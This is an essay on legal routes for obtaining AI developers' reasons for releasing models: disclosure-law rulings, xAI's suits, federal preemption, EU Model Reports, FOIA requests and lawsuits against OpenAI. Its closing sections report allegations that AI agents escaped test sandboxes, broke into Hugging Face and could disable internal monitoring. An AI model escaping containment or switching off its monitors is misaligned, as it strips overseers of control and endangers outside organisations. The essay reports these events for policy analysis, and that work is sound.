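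California argued that the law was only a transparency measure and that a platform with no definition of hate speech could say so. Smith answered that the state was still making companies reveal their views on fiercely debated subjects. He added that the disclosures were not commercial speech just because customers might find them useful. Customers might also want to know how a platform's managers vote, he said, but a law requiring the company to disclose this would hardly be regulating commercial speech.

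The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the law could pass. Smith suggested that a state could perhaps use a less restrictive alternative, making a platform publish a sample of removed posts without making it explain why it removed them. He didn't promise that such a law would survive. The suggestion is still discouraging for people who want reasons, because his alternative wouldn't require any.

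California gave up the disputed provisions in a settlement that became final in March 2025. According to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the state agreed that the provisions violated the First Amendment and paid $345,576 towards X's legal costs, and X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. Platforms must still post their terms and describe how they enforce them.

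A developer trying to block a law on deployment decisions would first quote Smith's phrase about reasons. The state would answer that he was writing about politics. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is contentious, but not in the same way as the definition of racism.

### Drug prices and climate risk

Two later Ninth Circuit rulings bear more directly on AI companies. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report large price increases and describe the factors behind them. A trial judge struck down the requirement in 2024 because it made companies express a view on the controversial topic of drug pricing. The state's lawyer told the appeals court that "why a person did a thing in the past is not subjective", Courthouse News Service reported.

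The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law in August 2025 as a regulation of commercial speech. Judge Koh wrote the opinion, and Judge Bea dissented in part (Koh and Bea, 2025, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*). The ruling is the best precedent for a law requiring AI developers to give reasons for deployment decisions, because Oregon asks a company why it made a particular decision about a particular product.

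A second helpful precedent comes from the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which in 2023 rejected a First Amendment challenge to a rule requiring companies to publish their reasons for buying back their own shares. But the court later struck down the rule because the Securities and Exchange Commission hadn't properly considered its costs and benefits.

The second Ninth Circuit ruling, from 9 November 2026, is less helpful. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court split 2–1 over two California climate laws. The state could require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these were facts relevant to investment and other transactions. It probably couldn't require them to report the financial risks they faced from climate change, because that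 called for predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements. The court also blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which it considered too remote from a company's own business.

Judge Bennett, who had sat on the *X Corp.* panel, would also have blocked the requirement that companies report their own emissions. In his view, facts about a company don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. A larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court could still take up the case.

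### Three sample duties

Suppose a state is considering three duties for AI developers, one for each kind of information a critic might want.

| Duty | Closest rulings | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of the safety tests you ran on this model | Companies' own emissions (upheld) | Good |
| Rate the model's risk of catastrophe as low, medium or high | Climate-related financial risk (blocked) | Poor |
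| Publish why you judged the model's risk acceptable | Drug prices (upheld); content moderation (blocked) | Uncertain |

Test results are facts about the company's own product, and customers can use them to compare models. The state would weaken its position if it chose the tests itself, since a company could then argue that the science behind them is in dispute, as the makers of glyphosate did about the required warning. The state would also have a harder time defending a requirement that covers models a company uses only internally, because nobody buys those and the link to a commercial transaction is much weaker.

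In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses "to opine on" those risks. Requiring a company to rate catastrophic risk would have the same problem, because a rating is a prediction. The state could improve its chances in court by asking which level the company had already assigned under its own safety framework, and on what date, which is close to what Representative Casar asked OpenAI. *X Corp.* shows that asking for an existing position isn't always safe, but a cybersecurity level is very different from a definition of hate speech.

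The wording matters most for the third duty. Asking a company why a risk is "acceptable" prompts it to argue that the model's benefits outweigh a chance of mass deaths, which is as much a moral judgement as a technical one. A state that copied Oregon would instead ask which factors led the company to release the model on the day it did. The company could answer in a paragraph that might say little, but it would still have to explain how its evidence led to its decision, which SB 53 doesn't require.

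If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have a better case than California had in *X Corp.*, because preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest. The dispute would be over whether requiring test results and outside audits could serve that interest without making the company explain itself, and the state might well lose.

The climate ruling may also threaten SB 53's requirement that companies summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. A company could argue that these summaries are predictive judgements made in the state's terms, since the legislature defined catastrophe. The state could reply that each company designs its own assessment, that the summary concerns a product the company is selling, and that deaths and damage are a less ideological subject than climate policy.

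### xAI's lawsuits

The first important ruling on an AI disclosure law will probably come in xAI's case against AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI claims that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague.

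On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He concluded that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He also rejected xAI's argument that the law was really meant to root out bias, because it doesn't mention bias. But he declined to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test and found it too early to say whether the law went further than necessary. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood (MLex, 2026).

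xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. No decision appears to have come out by early December. A win for California would help to protect laws that require facts about AI models, but it wouldn't settle whether a state can require reasons, because AB 2013 doesn't ask for any.

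xAI's other suit, filed on 9 April 2026, concerned Colorado's 2024 law on AI tools that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The company argued that the law compelled speech and favoured some viewpoints, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with its own equal-protection claim, the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law.

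No court ruled on any of these claims before Colorado replaced the law. On 14 May, the governor signed a version based on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. Legislators might have rewritten the law anyway, so the lawsuit was only part of the reason for the change. But a company can benefit from suing without winning in court, especially if the federal government supports its case.

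### Trade secrets and security

xAI told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. The concern is legitimate. A company can spend heavily to find out which data makes a model better, and if it has to publish the answer, its rivals get it for nothing. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property.

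The claim doesn't always succeed, though. Oregon's drug law allows the state to publish a trade secret when the public interest requires it. The trial judge called this an unconstitutional taking, but the Ninth Circuit upheld this part of the law too (FindLaw).

The case for withholding information is stronger when disclosing it could help someone do harm. An attacker can use a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards as instructions, and can learn what to avoid from a detailed description of a monitoring system. Even people who want more openness usually accept some redaction of such details, because the harm would fall on the public rather than on the company, as it does when a trade secret is lost.

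Both grounds are easy to abuse, because outsiders can't see what the company has removed. Theranos, the American blood-testing company, cited trade secrets when journalists asked how its machines worked, and the machines turned out to be unreliable. An AI company could similarly describe an embarrassing test result as a security risk. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California against xAI, argues that large technology companies have a monopoly on information about their systems and that disclosure laws can break it.

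Reasons are usually easier to publish safely than evidence. A developer might write, "The model helped testers complete four of the seven steps in making a nerve agent. Our limit is five, so we approved the release." The developer should withhold the names of the steps, but it has no good security reason to withhold the score, the limit or the conclusion, and a rival would learn little from them. A critic who receives a heavily redacted document can therefore ask for those items separately, and ask whether an independent reviewer has seen the full text.

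### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, a state law even if it survives in court. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed.

President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can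 Erase State AI* (2026). The order can make a state law expensive to defend, but SB 53 and AB 2013 remain in force.

The bills in Congress would do more to disclosure duties:

| Proposal, 2026 | Effect on state laws | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, 4 June | Three-year freeze on state regulation of how companies develop models | Before each release, the risks assessed, the results and the steps taken |
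| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | No "new substantive obligations" from states on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Federal rules for developers training models above 10^26 operations |
| Proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act, 19 November | Only state laws weaker than the federal one would give way | The same, with added duties on AI systems that help build new models |

The June draft would have ended AB 2013's training-data summaries, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also have replaced SB 53 with similar federal duties, added audits every six months, and raised the maximum fine to $1 million per violation per day. Critics would have gained a stronger version of the documents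 they already get. But the federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and states could not have required developers to give reasons in the meantime.

The industry argues that complying with a single standard would be less expensive than complying with dozens of different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

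Democrats' victory in the midterms made broad preemption less likely. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote both bills, now backs the revision that would spare stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

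Under Trahan's revision, a state could probably still require developers to give reasons for their deployment decisions, but only if its law counted as "more protective" than the federal one. A developer could argue that publishing an explanation doesn't make a model any safer. The full text had not appeared by the end of November, so it isn't clear who would decide whether a state law qualifies.

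## Explanations given to governments in confidence, and how outsiders obtain them

In the European Union, where the First Amendment doesn't apply, most of the leading AI developers have agreed to give officials in Brussels, in confidence, the written reasons that SB 53 lets them leave out. In the United States, developers can volunteer a new model for government testing before release, and the government has kept even the testing rules secret. Outsiders can request the documents in both places, but officials have several grounds for refusing.

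### What goes into a Model Report

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a method. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each model they put on the European market.

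The part that matters most to a critic is Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding". It asks for three things:

1. A detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin.
2. The foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
3. A description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

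Northlight, the invented company, might write that its model can find flaws in software but can't exploit them unaided, which puts it one level below the company's limit. It would then have to add that this argument fails if someone connects the model to a tool that does the exploiting. Readers would then know to watch for that after the release.

The code also prevents some of the vagueness in published system cards. A company normally has to define measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI didn't specify what score would have counted as "High" on AI research. A Model Report has to include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. A company that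 used no outside evaluator has to justify that.

A Model Report therefore covers nearly everything a written justification should. The main gap is that a company has to describe how it made the decision but doesn't expressly have to name who made it.

### The deadline and later updates

A company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, but only if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the company's reasons for proceeding, but most of the test details can wait for the full report.

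The company must also update the report if something materially undermines its justification. The code's examples include serious incidents involving the model or a similar one. Critics can therefore ask whether OpenAI updated its report on GPT-5.6 Sol after that model took part in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and, if not, why it thought its justification still held.

The Model Report comes closer to a legally backed deployment justification than any document under the American state laws, though its legal backing is indirect. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways. A signatory that sent no reasons would break the code rather than an article of the Act, but it would have to prove in another way that it had met its duties under Article 55. A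 company that withholds a model from the market doesn't owe a report on it.

The code has probably influenced what companies write down elsewhere. OpenAI's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework to document a justification follows Measure 7.2 closely.

### The public summary

Signatories have to disclose much less to the public than to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summary of a Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards, and the measure doesn't expressly require reasons for proceeding.

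The code creates no public register of these summaries, so a critic has to look for them on each company's website, where they may be called something else. An ordinary system card would probably count as one. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, contains roughly what a summary needs, but it doesn't explain how leadership decided to release the model, which OpenAI would have to explain in a Model Report.

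The AI Office can't simply publish the full reports, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that companies give them.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can demand

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, the one that requires Model Reports, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any of the code, but it still has to comply with the Act, and the AI Office can ask it for similar information.

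For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, test models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

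The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, who is a lawyer representing such companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and the press had reported the requests earlier that week. There were two sets:

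- One asked about models' safety and security, independent outside testing, and how companies monitor models already on the market.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for the summaries and for details of how the companies comply with copyright law.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv about the requests but didn't say which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. As reported, neither set of requests asked a company to justify a particular release. The AI Office could ask for that next, and a company that gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer would risk a fine.

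### Four routes for outsiders in Europe

| Route | Who can use it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Access-to-documents request | EU citizens, residents, and organisations registered there; the Commission has long accepted requests from others too | A copy of a document, or part of one |
| Complaint | Businesses that build on a model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office, which has also launched a complaint tool | An information request or investigation |
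| Alert by the scientific panel | Only the panel, a group of independent experts chosen by the Commission | An information request or investigation |
| Whistleblower report | Staff, former staff, contractors and others who learned of a breach through their work | An investigation, and sometimes protection for going public |

An access request is the only official way for an outsider to get a company's own document. An EU regulation from 2001 covers everything the Commission holds, including files that companies sent it. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or, in most cases, complain to the European Ombudsman.

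The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. These two exceptions are likely to matter most. A third, for public security, has no such override. The Commission will usually consult the company before it decides, and the company has good reason to object.

EU judges have let the Commission presume that whole files in competition investigations are confidential, without checking each document. But in 2020 the Court of Justice refused to apply a similar presumption to clinical study reports. PTC Therapeutics, an American company, had tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing one on its drug for muscular dystrophy. The court held that the company had to explain concretely how releasing particular passages would harm it.

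A Model Report resembles a clinical report more than a competition file, because a company submits it routinely about a product it wants to sell. That comparison would weaken once the AI Office opened an investigation into the model, so a request made before then has a better chance. It also makes sense to request only the company's reasons for proceeding, since they are less likely than the test details to contain secrets. The Commission might still argue that it never held a copy, because the code lets a company give access to its report through a link.

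The other routes may still lead to a better explanation, but it would go to the AI Office. A complaint should be as specific as the Midas Project's was in California. Mätzler also mentions a separate reporting channel for businesses that build on others' models. These businesses may know more than campaigners about how a model behaves in practice.

If the scientific panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can alert the AI Office. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Campaigners can't issue alerts, but they can send their evidence to the panel's members.

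Whistleblowers may know how a company really made its decision. The AI Office now has a tool for them, as the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had urged. EU law mostly protects people who report to their employer or the authorities, and it protects those who go public only in some cases, such as when officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. A researcher employed in San Francisco should get legal advice before disclosing anything, because the protection works through the national laws of EU countries and may not apply in California.

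### The White House's unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company got it. The government and the developer would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Companies may have felt less free to decline after 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

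*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI said within days of the order that it would comply. An official confirmed to CBS News that the government had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official gave no details about the framework's contents, although the White House was about to discuss it with companies. Another report quoted an official as saying that the government wouldn't "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

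The secrecy covers individual models too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Readers couldn't tell from this what the government tested, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

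Under this framework, as far as the order describes it, a developer gives the government access to a model but, unlike under the European code, doesn't have to supply its reasons for releasing it. The government's files might therefore contain test results but no justification from the company for outsiders to obtain. Publishing the framework would still help critics, because they could ask a company whether it had followed each step and why it released the model if the tests found a problem.

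### Protect Democracy's request

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act lets anyone, American or not, ask a federal agency for records it already holds. It doesn't cover companies, Congress or the president's closest staff. An agency normally has 20 working days to reply, and a requester who can show an urgent need can ask for priority. Someone who gets no reply in time, or loses an appeal inside the agency, can sue.

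Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) shows how quickly a prepared requester can move. The group asked four agencies on 7 August for fast treatment of its request, arguing that new models would pass through the secret review within weeks. On 17 August the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group appealed the next day and sued all four agencies on 1 September.

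The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 overdue requests in a quarter when only 13 new ones arrived. A group without lawyers might have waited much longer.

By mid-September Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would withhold every page. It did have to provide a list describing each record and the grounds for withholding it, known as a Vaughn index after a 1973 court case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

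| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June to September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information, and Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 5 protects internal government advice and drafts, legal advice, and communications with the president. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that a company or other outsider gave the government.

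The government's case looks weakest on the framework itself. An official had reportedly described it as unclassified, and Protect Democracy wasn't asking for the classified tests that determine which models it covers. The government may have classified the text later, which it can do under strict conditions. It would then still have to release any part it could reasonably separate from the secrets, but it claims there is none. Exemption 5 is also a poor fit, because a finished framework is no longer a draft and the government had apparently shared it with companies. The protection for presidential communications is broader and may be the government's best argument. A judge can read the seven pages in private to decide. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

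Even without the documents, the list confirms that the framework is a short written document and that officials were still writing to AI companies about trusted partners in mid-September.

### Getting round the exemption for company files

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act would be the main obstacle for anyone seeking a company's reasons for releasing a model. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Until then, courts had often asked whether disclosure would substantially harm a company's competitive position. Now business information can count as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government with an assurance of privacy, both of which an AI developer can easily arrange.

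An agency also usually notifies a company before releasing files the company submitted, and the company can sue to stop the release. It therefore makes sense to ask for records that officials created, such as a record of when they received a model, their agreement with the developer and their own test report. Exemption 4 doesn't protect an official's own conclusions unless they reveal what the company submitted. Critics should also ask for any parts of a withheld record that can be released separately, as Protect Democracy did in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

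Outsiders can use a similar route in Britain, because the AI Security Institute is part of a government department that must answer freedom-of-information requests. The department can refuse on grounds of national security, confidentiality or commercial harm. A request for the date the institute first received Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been harder to refuse than one for the institute's test results, and critics could have made it without going through Google.

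### Candour or publication

Confidentiality can produce a more useful document. A company that writes only for the AI Office can describe exactly how testers got past its safeguards, admit that its experts disagreed, and include results that would help an attacker or a rival. If it had to publish everything, its lawyers would probably remove the doubts first. Aviation provides some support for this. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA in confidence since 1976, and in very large numbers, partly because they are rarely punished for honest errors they report.

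A confidential report helps only if officials read it closely and act on it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office had too few staff, and endorsed a call to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Officials may also hesitate to act against American companies while President Trump is threatening the EU over its digital rules. Outsiders can do some of the checking if a document is published. The Midas Project could compare GPT-5.3-Codex's card with OpenAI's framework only because both were public.

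Companies give the European Medicines Agency detailed files on their drugs, and for each drug it approves, the agency publishes its own report explaining why the benefits outweigh the risks. NASA publishes pilots' reports after removing details that would identify the pilots. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so it has no approvals to explain, but it could publish a short assessment of each company's justification.

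The code lets companies deliver a Model Report through a public link, so they can remove the dangerous details and publish their reasons for releasing the model. A critic can ask each signatory for that section. The company can't reply that writing it would take months, because it should have sent the section to Brussels by the day it released the model.

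## Lawsuits and investigative subpoenas

Outsiders have no better way to learn what a company thought when it released a model than to sue it. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal records and question executives under oath, and a company that could refuse a campaigner's request for its reasons can't lawfully ignore a court order. But most cases end before the public sees any of this evidence, and court cases have so far revealed very little about why an AI developer released a particular model.

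### From complaint to public record

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what the defendant did and which laws it broke. The times below are rough figures for a large case in an American court.

| Stage | What outsiders may learn | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff's version, sometimes with quotations from internal records | Public within days |
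| Attempt to have the case dismissed | The company's legal arguments, but rarely its reasons | Three months to a year |
| Discovery | Almost nothing, because the two sides exchange documents privately | One to two years |
| Motions before trial | Documents and sworn interviews that either side attaches, unless the judge seals them | Several months |
| Trial | Testimony and exhibits | A few weeks, often two to four years after the complaint |
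| Judgment or settlement | The court's findings, or whatever terms the parties agree to publish | An appeal can add a year or more |

Discovery produces most of the evidence, but judges usually approve a protective order. The order lets each side mark documents as confidential and stops the other from sharing them with the press or the public.

The public is more likely to see a company's email if one side attaches it to a motion. If the motion concerns the substance of the case, federal courts in California require the company to give compelling reasons for keeping the email sealed, and embarrassment isn't enough. Journalists and nonprofits can ask the judge to unseal a document even if they aren't part of the lawsuit. This costs far less than suing, and it works best when they can name the document they want, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch.

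Only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. Judges dismiss some, and the parties settle many. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Seven months later, a judge let most of her claims go ahead. The parties settled in January 2026 without publishing the terms, so no executive had to explain to a jury why Character.AI had thought its chatbot was safe for teenagers.

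A settlement can also require a company to make internal records public. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry put millions of pages of internal documents in a public archive. A state official is more likely to insist on such a term than a family that needs compensation. The term would also raise fewer First Amendment problems than a law requiring disclosure, because the company would have agreed to it.

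### GPT-4o and the one-week test

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months. His parents alleged that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of safety testing into one week. They also alleged that Sam Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

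Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, made much the same allegation about the launch. Four were over suicides, and three were brought by people who said ChatGPT had caused delusions or breakdowns. In an amended complaint in Allan Brooks's suit, one of the seven, Tech Justice Law (2025) accused Altman of putting "a rushed market release" ahead of the safety of vulnerable users.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman as a defendant. It repeated the claims about the one-week evaluation and the overruled staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. It also alleged in its complaint that Altman "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit and put into production". If Florida can prove this, the public will learn who made the decisions, information that OpenAI's system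 cards leave out.

Florida also argues that OpenAI deceived customers by advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable. The state is seeking damages and an end to these practices, and its prosecutors have opened a separate criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

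OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It said in court that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. When Florida cited two shootings, OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek real-world support, Action News Jax reported. OpenAI addressed its testing separately in July 2024, when a spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the company hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

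In the same article, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, admitted that the testing had been "squeezed". Florida quotes the remark, which came from a reporter's source rather than from discovery. The best public evidence about the release therefore predates all of these lawsuits.

Most of the records made public in the cases are conversations with the chatbot. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes court documents containing more than 270 messages between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. These messages show what the model told a user, but not what OpenAI knew when it released the model. The test schedule and the messages between Altman and his safety staff would be much more useful. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI released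 GPT-4o too soon.

The type of claim affects whether records of a deployment decision matter. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition and "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a duty to protect someone and performing it carelessly. Under strict liability, a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was defective, however careful the company was. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company behaved unreasonably, and so has good grounds to demand the records of its decision. People who mainly want those records therefore benefit if the negligence claims survive.

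### What the Musk trial revealed

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in federal court in August 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case reached trial in spring 2026.

Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman couldn't be trusted, and one of their examples concerned a model release, though the lawsuit wasn't about releases. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded interview that Altman had told her the legal department had said a new model didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel with Microsoft that reviewed models before release. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer at the time, and his account didn't match Altman's.

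Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* had reported this episode in 2025 and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, so the trial mainly added sworn testimony. That testimony is still more informative than anything OpenAI has published about the release, but it covers whether the model needed a review, not what the reviewers thought of its risks.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read from his private diary in court. Less than a month later, Florida quoted the diary, including the line "Making the money for us sounds great and all", and cited press coverage of the trial as its source. The entry was about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and did not concern any model. But records made public in one case are available to every later plaintiff without another legal fight.

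Musk's claims failed because he sued too late, but the testimony remains public. Critics can therefore gain from a case that the plaintiff loses, even one brought by a business rival.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He served an investigative subpoena in September and sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

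The state makes two claims:

1. **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
2. **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

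Both of Bonta's claims rest on much older laws that apply to any business. He didn't need SB 53, and the caption of his complaint doesn't cite it.

The first claim matters more to people who want written reasons, because it treats OpenAI's published safety assurances as statements that must be true. The table draws on the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and, for the October disclosure, the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

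| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | Why the state calls it misleading |
|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards when training and experimenting, and broke its own internal policies |
| Experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
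| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later, and disclosed in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring |
| Its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were strong enough to contain the models | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient |

OpenAI may have had a good reason for removing safeguards during tests, because testers can't measure everything a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. But the company would then have to explain why it trusted the sandbox to contain a model without safeguards. Outsiders almost never see that kind of justification for a decision about internal use.

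The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, some "self-serving" blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about.

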